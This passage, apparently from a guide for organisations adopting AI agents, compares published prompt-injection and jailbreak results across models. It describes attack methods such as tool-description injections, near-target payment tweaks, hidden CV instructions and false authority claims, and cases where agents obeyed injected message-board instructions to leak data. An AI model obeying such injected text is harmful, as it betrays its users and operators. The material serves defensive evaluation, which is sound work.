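He et al. measured both how many attacks succeeded and how many of the user's tasks the agent completed, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-4B against attacks that imitated the markers separating parts of a conversation.

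| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from reading | 0.95% | 33.81% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE, He and colleagues' training method | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard blocked almost every attack, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks as it did with no defence. The filter discards everything the tool returned, including the information the user needed. A test without attacks would not have revealed this drop, because the agent did slightly better there with PromptGuard than without it. PromptGuard was also less effective against injections that used details of the agent's tools, 31.19% of which got through.

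For the insurer, discarding a suspicious email is much better than paying a thief. But if its filter discards whole emails, anyone who can put an injection in a garage's estimate could block a genuine claim. The insurer needs to know what the agent does after it detects an attack, and whether a person will see the claim.

A high completion rate doesn't show that an agent resisted an attack, because it can do the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. In one of He and colleagues' tests, a model with a rival defence completed the user's task in 92.5% of runs, but attackers hijacked it in 30%. It must therefore have done both tasks in at least 22.5% of runs, and a user who saw the finished work might not have noticed anything wrong. The most useful single figure for an adopter is the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

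## What developers and outside testers publish

An adopter can learn a good deal about a candidate without testing it, mainly from its system card, where the developer reports its own tests of the model at release. The cards are more reliable for comparing models from the same developer than from different ones, because each developer chooses its own attacks and way of counting results.

### Recent system cards side by side

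The table shows the main prompt-injection tests in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Both companies have since released newer models, but these cards describe the test conditions in enough detail to compare them. GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI built. The Claude figures here and below are for models with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

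| Model and publisher | Surface | Attempts | Attacks | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Anthropic | Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Automated attacker | Off / detectors on | 0.56% / 0.18% of attempts |
| Opus 5, Anthropic | Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Automated attacker | Off / detectors on | 0.54% / 0.25% of attempts |
| Opus 5, Anthropic | Browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Professional testers | Off / auto mode | 3.70% / 0% of attempts |
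| Opus 5, Anthropic | Coding, computer use, other tools | Up to 15 | Fixed set of 1,130 from Gray Swan | Off | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Muse Spark (Meta), Anthropic | Same | Up to 15 | Same | Unknown | 16.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Third-party content | Average per query | GPT-Red | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Coding, computer use, other tools | Up to 15 | Fixed set of 1,810 from Gray Swan | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

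Few of these figures are directly comparable. Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.56% in coding come from tests with different attackers and scenarios, so the lower figure doesn't show that Astra is more resistant. The two Gray Swan tests are the most comparable, though they used different sets of attacks.

An adopter should look up the exact model it plans to use, because cheaper models in a family can be much weaker than the flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, covers the models behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT. According to 鲍's Chinese news report on the update, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. Astra had resisted 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than the previous generation's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted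 96.23%.

Anthropic found a similar spread within the GPT-5.6 family. On the set of 1,130 attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% against Sol, 30.4% against the cheaper Terra and 43.9% against Luna, the cheapest.

A newer version can also be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in both new models and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly mitigated.

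### Eight results for one model

Published figures for a single model can differ widely, as they do for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security vendor NeuralTrust reported two scores from the model's card at launch. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covered a 3 August update that added results for GPT-Red. The other figures come from the Opus 5 and Astra cards.

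| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tester | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Known injections through connectors, which link a model to other services | OpenAI | 0% |
| Known injections in the results of function calls | OpenAI | About 9% |
| GPT-Red, direct attacks | OpenAI | About 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | OpenAI | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan's attacks (1,130), one attempt | Anthropic | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan's attacks (1,130), within 15 attempts | Anthropic | 20.0% |
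| Gray Swan's attacks (1,810), within 15 attempts | OpenAI, with Gray Swan | 27.0% |
| Message board with harmful instructions | OpenAI | 52% |

In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions from the developer or operator. The insurer's email agent faces mostly indirect attacks, for which OpenAI's figure is about 75 times the 0.05% it gives for direct attacks. An adopter who saw only the direct-attack figure would badly underestimate the agent's risk.

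Anthropic's 3.1% and 20.0% come from the same test, the first with one attempt and the second with up to 15. OpenAI's 3.77% is probably close to Anthropic's 3.1% by coincidence, since the attacks were different.

OpenAI trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, a strong attacker that beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in an earlier OpenAI test, compared with 13% for human attackers. But a model may learn to resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers, and Astra's results suggest that this has happened. Between Sol and Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%, even though Astra had safeguards switched on. Gray Swan's rates count success within 15 attempts, which can make an improvement look smaller, so the true difference between the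 two tests may be narrower.

Anthropic published a test in which a single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol. Anthropic has an obvious interest in publishing that result, and it chose the attacks. However, it tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards that favoured Sol.

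OpenAI's own results are the best evidence that Anthropic didn't treat Sol unfairly. OpenAI used a larger Gray Swan set, which included attacks from April 2026 as well as the first quarter, and Sol did worse on it than in Anthropic's test. OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate its own model's weakness, although it had a reason to publish a poor score for the old model beside a better one for the new.

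Opus 5 and Astra can also be roughly compared through their results relative to Sol. In Anthropic's test, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was a tenth of the rate against Sol. In OpenAI's, the rate against Astra was just under a third of Sol's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, especially as Opus 5 had no safeguards. But the ratios might change with a different set of attacks, so an adopter choosing between them should still test both on the same set.

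OpenAI has dropped the two tests in the first rows, which it considers saturated by recent models. It explained in its card for GPT-5.2 that the tests used known attacks. But Sol still failed about 9% of the time on function calls, which the insurer's agent would rely on to look up claims and change records.

The message-board result is easy to miss because OpenAI put it in the card's alignment chapter instead of the prompt injection section. The agent had a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures, so 52% does not estimate the risk in ordinary use. The result still shows that a model with a low failure rate against one attacker can fail more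 than half the time in a differently designed situation.

### Safeguards and surfaces

The next table compares four Claude models on the tests in the Opus 5 card. The Gray Swan column gives the success rate within 15 attempts, and the others give the share of single attempts that succeeded, so the figures are comparable only within a column. Safeguards were off except in the last column.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Browser, auto mode on |
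|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |

In the browser, safeguards mattered far more than the choice of model. Without them, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, about 34 times the rate for Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against the other three models. The four models were practically equal on this test for someone buying Anthropic's finished product with auto mode.

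An adopter building its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 would start much closer to 31.5%, the figure Anthropic measured with detectors switched off to test the model alone. Anthropic's own product, Cowork, always uses detectors.

Other safeguards helped much less. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through screenshots, detectors reduced the attack success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight. Auto mode also checks the agent's actions, which may explain most of its advantage in the browser. This is a guess, because the card has no browser results with detectors alone.

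The models also rank differently on different surfaces. Mythos 5 was nearly as resistant as Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but almost as weak as Opus 4.8 in the browser. Sonnet 5 came last on the benchmark but first in both coding and the browser. Someone who picked a model by its benchmark score could choose the wrong one for a browser agent.

The summary at the front of a card can hide such differences. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its vulnerability to attack, but highlighted Mythos 5's result on a Gray Swan benchmark, the best so far. Anthropic applied these findings to Fable 5 as well. Anyone planning a browser agent on Fable 5 needed the detailed browser figures much more than the benchmark result.

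### Attacks by users

For a public chatbot, the jailbreak results matter more than the injection results. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaps like this can exaggerate progress when the test is a fixed set of prompts, because OpenAI has attacking models write such prompts specifically to beat its older models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models then score badly by design.

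OpenAI tests Astra on fixed sets of prompts, half of them written by an attacker that it kept out of training, to check that the model has not merely learned to resist familiar attacks. It also uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. These tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production.

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak sets cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the insurer would learn little from them about whether its chatbot might promise cover that a policy excludes.

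Anthropic reports both how often its models refuse harmful requests and how often they help with legitimate ones, so an adopter can see whether a model that refuses more also helps less. In one test of coding agents, without any jailbreak, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%. But Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 91.55% of permitted requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, while Opus 5 succeeded on 99.82%. A company that wants an agent to test its own network might reasonably prefer Opus 5.

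For some tests, Anthropic publishes separate results for its own app and for the API without a system prompt. The app's system prompt improves how the model handles harmful requests, so the API results are more relevant to an adopter writing its own system prompt.

### Google and the open-weight developers

Google publishes model cards, its equivalent of system cards, but not always promptly or for every model. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, listed one for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the models PromptArmor reports attacking successfully.

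In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It later published a six-page model card, but an AI governance expert told Fortune that the card's safety information was "meager". Google denied breaking any commitments and promised a fuller report. The AI Agent Index, a university project, notes that Google gave no absolute numbers for the model's tests against its usage policy.

Google has explained its methods more fully. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks Gemini when the model can use tools to reach a user's data. Google has also described how specialist teams attack Gemini in its Workspace office software and catalogue new attack methods. These accounts are useful background, but an adopter still needs a recent attack success rate for the particular model.

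Other companies' tests can fill part of the gap. Anthropic included Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Gray Swan comparison but warned that the result wasn't directly comparable, because people had developed some of the attacks against that model. The figure for Meta's Muse Spark doesn't carry that warning.

Anyone adopting an open-weight model has to check whether the developer tested the weights alone. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate on its own, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and considerably better with a separate risk-control system. People who download the weights do not get that system.

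### Government institutes

CAISI, the US government centre, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Agents based on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

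CAISI sells no products, but it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American AI abroad, so the comparison served its parent department's interests. Filters on the hosted American models could also explain part of the gap. Still, the differences are very large, and other researchers can repeat the tests on the same DeepSeek models because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security. In Gray Swan's competition, to which CAISI contributed, attackers succeeded less often against Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, than against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The DeepSeek results are also more than a year old, and a ratio such as "12 times" does not show the actual rate for either group.

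The UK AI Security Institute also has no competing model. Much of its published work on new models concerns dangers other than hijacking by outsiders. For the Opus 5 card, for example, it tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and looked for misaligned behaviour. The benchmark that it and CAISI helped Gray Swan build may be its most direct help to an adopter worried about prompt injection.

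Outside testers who want early access depend on the developer's timetable. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI gave it versions that ordinary customers cannot get, including one with no biological safeguards. With this access, SecureBio found the missing refusals in time for OpenAI to restore them. But SecureBio did not publish its findings until 2 December, so a company that adopted the model on its first day could not have read them beforehand.

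### Leaderboards and their owners

The organisations that publicly rank models have their own interests. Gray Swan sells attack-testing tools, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use its services. It would gain little by favouring one over the other, but it depends on developers' cooperation. FAR.AI works for some of the companies whose models it ranks. Security vendors such as PromptArmor and NeuralTrust benefit from alarming results.

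Given these interests, a poor result is most convincing when the developer publishes it, as OpenAI did with the 27.0% for Sol. If a tester who would profit from finding a weakness, such as a security vendor, tries hard to break a candidate and fails, that should reassure an adopter more than a low rate in the developer's own card.

Outsiders can rarely reproduce a ranking in full. Publishing working attacks would let others check the results, but it would also help attackers and let developers train against the test. The 95 attacks Gray Swan published after its competition allow a rough check of an open-weight candidate, but to check the leading closed models, an adopter needs Gray Swan's help or its own attacks.

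A single successful demonstration, like those PromptArmor publishes, is easier to use. If it involves a task like the adopter's, the adopter can ask the vendor for the details and try the attack on its own system. However, a demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not how often it works.

### What is seldom disclosed

Even the more detailed cards leave out information an adopter needs. Anthropic reports how many scenarios had successful attacks, but not the success rate in each. The insurer would want to know whether the one computer-use scenario where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded involved anything like a claims system.

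Readers also often can't tell how closely a test resembled the model's training. Anthropic states that its browser environments never appeared in training. An adopter should ask for the same assurance about every test, particularly when a developer has entered several rounds of the same competition.

The attackers may not have had a chance to adapt to the final model, as in Anthropic's coding test. For earlier models, Anthropic invited people to attack the latest version directly and published the results. It was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the model's card.

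Neither company's section on prompt injection gives the share of users' tasks that the agent still completed under attack, so an adopter can't tell how much the safeguards reduce the useful work the agent does.

Some kinds of attack hardly appear in published tests. The card for Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, but its table of contents lists no tests for poisoned training data, extraction of system prompts or attacks that run up costs. OpenAI's image tests for Astra use forbidden requests that combine text and pictures, rather than photographs altered to make the model misread them.

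Cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in its first month, once to correct health scores because the test had been misconfigured. OpenAI also warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than those first released. An adopter should therefore save a dated copy of any card it relies on and record the exact model version.

The small supplier of the insurer's photograph classifier probably has no system card. The insurer could send the supplier the column headings from this section's first table and ask it to fill in a row for each test it has run.

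## Whether a comparison between models holds in another setting

A published ranking helps an adopter only if the model that did better in the test would also do better in the adopter's system. Researchers have checked this by changing one feature of a test, such as where the attack text enters, and seeing whether the models keep their order. In some of these experiments, a model that did far better than another before the change did worse after it.

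### The entry point

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to a tool that an attacker controlled. They put the same attack text at the end of either the tool's output or its description. The tasks came from AgentDojo's four simulated settings: banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack.

The table gives the average share of successful attacks across the four settings for seven of the models.

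| Model | Attack in the tool's output | Attack in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

Gemini-3-Flash looked far safer than GPT-4.1 when the attack came in the output, but far less safe when it came in the description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between these two entry points. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so the order at one entry point was almost no help in predicting the order at the other. Gemini-3-Flash was in 11 of the reversed pairs. With both it and GPT-5.4 removed, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs still changed order.

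Most tests of prompt injection use only tool outputs. For the median model, this understated the risk at the worse entry point by only 1.4 percentage points, but the mean was 9.1 points, mainly because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. These were the only two models with an attack success rate below 10% on tool outputs, so the usual test was most misleading about the models that looked safest.

A model's weaker entry point was often the same from one kind of task to another. Sakib and colleagues used three of the four settings to predict the weaker entry point in the remaining one, and were right in 76.9% of cases. That is only modestly better than always guessing the tool's output, which was the weaker entry point in 31 of the 52 cases (about 60%). Predicting from other developers' models didn't work at all, but trying five attacks at both entry points and then continuing with the weaker one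 gave nearly three-quarters of the benefit of testing both in full.

How well a defence worked also depended on the entry point. With three models in the banking setting, repeating the user's request in the prompt reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through descriptions stayed above 50%. A filter that withholds tools from the model stopped every attack at both entry points, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

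The main results all come from one attack text, so the share of reversals could be quite different with other texts. In a small repeat with simpler tasks, the weaker entry point stayed the same for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 but changed from outputs to descriptions for Llama 3.3 70B.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much more stable ranking of models in *ClawSafety*. They attacked five models through emails, web pages and skill files (working instructions that an agent tends to trust). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant at all three entry points, followed each time by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.1. However, five models give only ten pairs to compare, and the attack text differed between entry points.

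The insurer only needs a ranking that holds for its own email agent. If it writes all the agent's tools itself, outsiders can't edit the tool descriptions, so it needs only the results for attacks through tool outputs. If it installs tools from other companies, it also needs the results for attacks through tool descriptions.

### The attacker's goal

In most tests the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's task, but a real attacker's goal may be much closer to it. For example, a garage might want an insurer's AI agent to pay the right claim but £200 too much.

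Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, call such attempts near-target attacks. In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment. The usual attack is an instruction to change the user's password. A near-target attack is an instruction to schedule the payment a day late, which counts as a wrong result, or to send 51 instead of 50, which counts as a harmful one.

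A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentDojo succeeded 0.8% of the time when the attacker pursued an unrelated goal and 13.7% of the time when the attacker sought a plausible wrong result. The next table shows the share of AgentDojo cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Wrong result | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
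| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |

Attacks succeeded almost equally often against the first five models when the attacker's goal was unrelated to the user's task. But when the goal was a plausible wrong result, attacks on Sol succeeded more than four times as often as attacks on Opus 5. Gong and colleagues suggest that models may reject instructions that obviously abandon the user's task but accept ones that look relevant to it.

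Some of this gap may come from how success was measured. On AgentDojo, a near-target attack counted as successful if the agent called the right tool with the right details, while an attack with an unrelated goal counted only if the simulated environment had changed. But the gap was just as clear in text tasks, such as answering questions about a document, where the same AI judge assessed both kinds of attack. In those tasks, three attempts against Sol succeeded in 0.4% of cases with unrelated goals and 33.0% with wrong results.

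The comparison between models is less certain. Sol ran without step-by-step reasoning, whereas Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash ran with a little. The model that wrote the attacks also had access to the user's request and a correct answer, which few outsiders would have.

Injections differ in many other ways. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) lists nine, including whether the attack waits for a certain condition and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Most of the nine benchmarks examined in the paper cover only a small part of this range, and 13% of the possible pairings of features appear in none of them.

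### Length, position and wording

An applicant who hides a line in a CV also chooses where to put it. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School study, tested whether the position matters. The researchers asked models to grade papers and hid instructions at the beginning, middle or end telling the models to award full marks. They ran about 40,000 trials on 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers.

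Claude Opus 4.5's marks hardly changed, and GPT-5.2's changed too little to matter. GPT-4o mini's rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and the largest increases came from long injections at the end. Gemini 3 Pro's rose by more than 10 points when a long injection was at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper, but an injection at the end had no effect. A tester who always put the injection at the end would have thought Gemini 3 Pro about as safe as the Claude and GPT-5.2 models. The leading models mentioned finding an injection in only 1.4% of trials, so an employer using one would rarely learn that an applicant had tried to cheat.

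Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *LongPIBench* that injections worked best in the middle or at the end of a document. In code reviews by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 53% at the front to 87% at the end. No position seems to be worst for every model.

A defence that works on short texts may also fail on longer ones. Attacks on Meta's SecAlign 8B, a smaller relative of the 70B model in the table above, succeeded at most 1% of the time on three benchmarks of short texts, but 78% of the time on long documents. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the tasks changed too, and the 78% matches results for a stronger attack than the one named in the comparison. Liu and colleagues report that adding harmless text made a difference by itself, though they can't yet explain why.

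The wording of an injection could matter even more. In a CV-screening test, GPT-4.1 called 5% of applicants qualified without an attack. This rose to 27% when hidden text ordered the model to ignore its instructions, and to 98% when the hidden text was written as if by hiring staff. False claims of authority also worked on the newer GPT-5.6, which gave the result the attacker wanted in 61% of cases, averaged over four tasks, compared with 8% without an attack. Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple orders to give full marks, so their reassuring results for the leading models may not hold against a convincing false claim of authority.

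### Attacks prepared on another model

An adopter could save time by preparing attacks on a small open-weight model and running them on every candidate. Hofer and colleagues tested how well this works. They used the weights of Qwen3-4B to search for strings of characters that made an attack succeed, kept attacks that had worked at least sometimes on that model, and tried them on seven other models.

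| Target | Attacks made for one task | Attacks made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original target | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The attacks often worked on much larger models from the same developer, but hardly ever on those from other developers. That difference is weak evidence of how safe the other developers' models are. When Hofer and colleagues developed attacks in ordinary language against GPT-5 itself, 4.7% succeeded, and at least one of four separate attempts succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. Claims to override the agent's instructions were often sufficient against Qwen3-4B but mostly failed against GPT-5, which was more vulnerable to text that looked like a normal part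 of its task.

Reusing attacks designed against one open-weight model makes the same developer's other models look more vulnerable than their competitors. Attacking each candidate directly, with the same effort, would be a fairer comparison.

The experiment covered only one source model and one method of building attacks. Attacks written as readable text may transfer between models better than strings of odd characters. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports that attacks prepared on an open-weight coding model worked on agents using other models, and that more capable models were more susceptible. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that succeeded against the strongest model also often worked on the rest.

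### Step-by-step reasoning

Published tests differ in whether the model reasons before it acts, and the effect of reasoning varies. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that attacks on Qwen-Flash succeeded more often with reasoning than without it in nearly every setting. In banking tasks, the success rate of a plain injection rose from 33.3% to 66.0%. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's safety score against jailbreaks fell from 75.6% to 52.0% with reasoning.

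Qwen3-235B was slightly more resistant with reasoning in the transfer tests, and a low level of reasoning made no practical difference to GPT-5.2's grading. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 went in opposite directions in coding and browser tests.

An average can also hide part of the change. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to obey an injection in the same situations with and without reasoning. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed. Turning on reasoning to improve an agent's work may therefore remove some weaknesses and create others.

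### The software around the model

Wei and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent programs. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases with OpenClaw, 45.8% with NemoClaw and 48.6% with Nanobot. These differences could be due to chance, since there were at most 120 cases per program. The weakest entry point also changed, from skill files in OpenClaw to emails in Nanobot. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) sent 65 attack prompts to each of two agent frameworks. AutoGen refused 52.3% of them, significantly more than the other framework.

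*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest experiment on surrounding software, tested six models for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and telling users what they want to hear. It did not involve attacks. Each model ran directly and inside three kinds of software, for more than 60,000 evaluations in all. The software accounted for 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1%.

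The average effect was small, but some individual models changed a lot. Software that splits a question into parts and combines the answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for not simply agreeing with users by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If resistance to attack behaves in the same way, surrounding software will change rankings little on average, but it could still reverse the order of the two models an adopter is choosing between.

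### Versions that change without notice

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers update a hosted model's weights, safety policies and servers without changing the address that customers' software uses. It also cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that, as a result, the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

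Two experiments suggest that such changes can be large. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o, which should have stayed the same. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none. The researchers infer that the model had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed when the test was repeated two months later under the same model name. Neither experiment measured resistance to attack, so it is unclear how much that could change. An adopter can check for changes in resistance by rerunning the same small set of attacks at regular intervals.

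The evidence is better for new versions that developers announce. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four model families. Attack success rose by 8% for the GPT models and 10% for the Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude models still gave the least harmful answers, and Pixtral models still gave the most harmful.

A new version may also have different weaknesses even if its overall attack success rate is similar. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the safety training data had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than repeating the training run did.

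### Which differences recur

In tests of harmful answers, the models at the top and bottom of a ranking tend to stay there when the benchmark or scoring method changes, while those in the middle move. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under many combinations of benchmark and scoring method, and one middle-ranked model moved across nine positions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored the same answers from six models with 12 versions of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank, but some in the middle did.

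Benchmarks for agents agree much less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared four and found that their rankings were essentially unrelated, with an agreement score of 0.10, where 1 is perfect. Some disagreement is natural, because two of the four test prompt injection while another tests misbehaviour that needs no attacker. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also found that three agent benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. One of them, AgentHarm, agreed fairly well with a jailbreak test (correlation 0.72), probably because both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

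The table below compares models from three leading developers on this section's injection tests. Lower figures are better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading, rise in marks (Wanjura and colleagues) | Opus 4.5: near zero | GPT-5.2: very small | 3 Pro: over 10 points in the worst positions |
| Personal agents (Wei and colleagues) | Sonnet 4.6: 40.0% | GPT-5.1: 75.0% | 2.5 Pro: 55.0% |
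| Wrong results, agents (Gong and colleagues) | Opus 5: 7.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 32.4% | 3.7 Flash: 10.9% |
| Wrong results, text tasks (Gong and colleagues) | Opus 5: 19.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.0% | 3.7 Flash: 9.6% |
| Tool outputs (Sakib and colleagues) | Not tested | GPT-5.4: 0.0% | 3 Flash: 8.8% |
| Tool descriptions (Sakib and colleagues) | Not tested | GPT-5.4: 29.4% | 3 Flash: 74.6% |

The Claude models' lead recurs more often than any other difference between models. They did best in three of the four tests that included them and in Gray Swan's competition. The exception is the text tasks, where Gemini 3.7 Flash gave half as many wrong results. Changing the entry point reversed many other comparisons, but whether it would reverse this one is untested because Sakib and colleagues included no Claude model.

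The GPT and Gemini models rank in a different order in different tests. The GPT models did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan's competition, but in the tests by Wei and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5.1 than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rankings differ partly because the tests used different versions of some models, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the same versions in both. An adopter can't decide between the two families from published rankings.

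Small or old models are not always the easiest to hijack. GPT-4o mini did worst in the grading study, but attacks through tool descriptions succeeded against it only 6.7% of the time, far less often than against GPT-5.4. Sometimes a low attack success rate may just mean the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Hofer and colleagues suspect this of Gemma 3 4B, which resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at its users' tasks.

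## What has happened to agents in real use

Published rankings disagree so often that an adopter may prefer evidence from agents in ordinary use, though there is less of it. Researchers have repeatedly broken into live agents, but few criminal attacks are known, and most of the injected instructions found on the public web are crude.

### Two tests on live agents

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained its automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, by self-play alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack. Each training scenario had its own small threat model, which set out what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as success.

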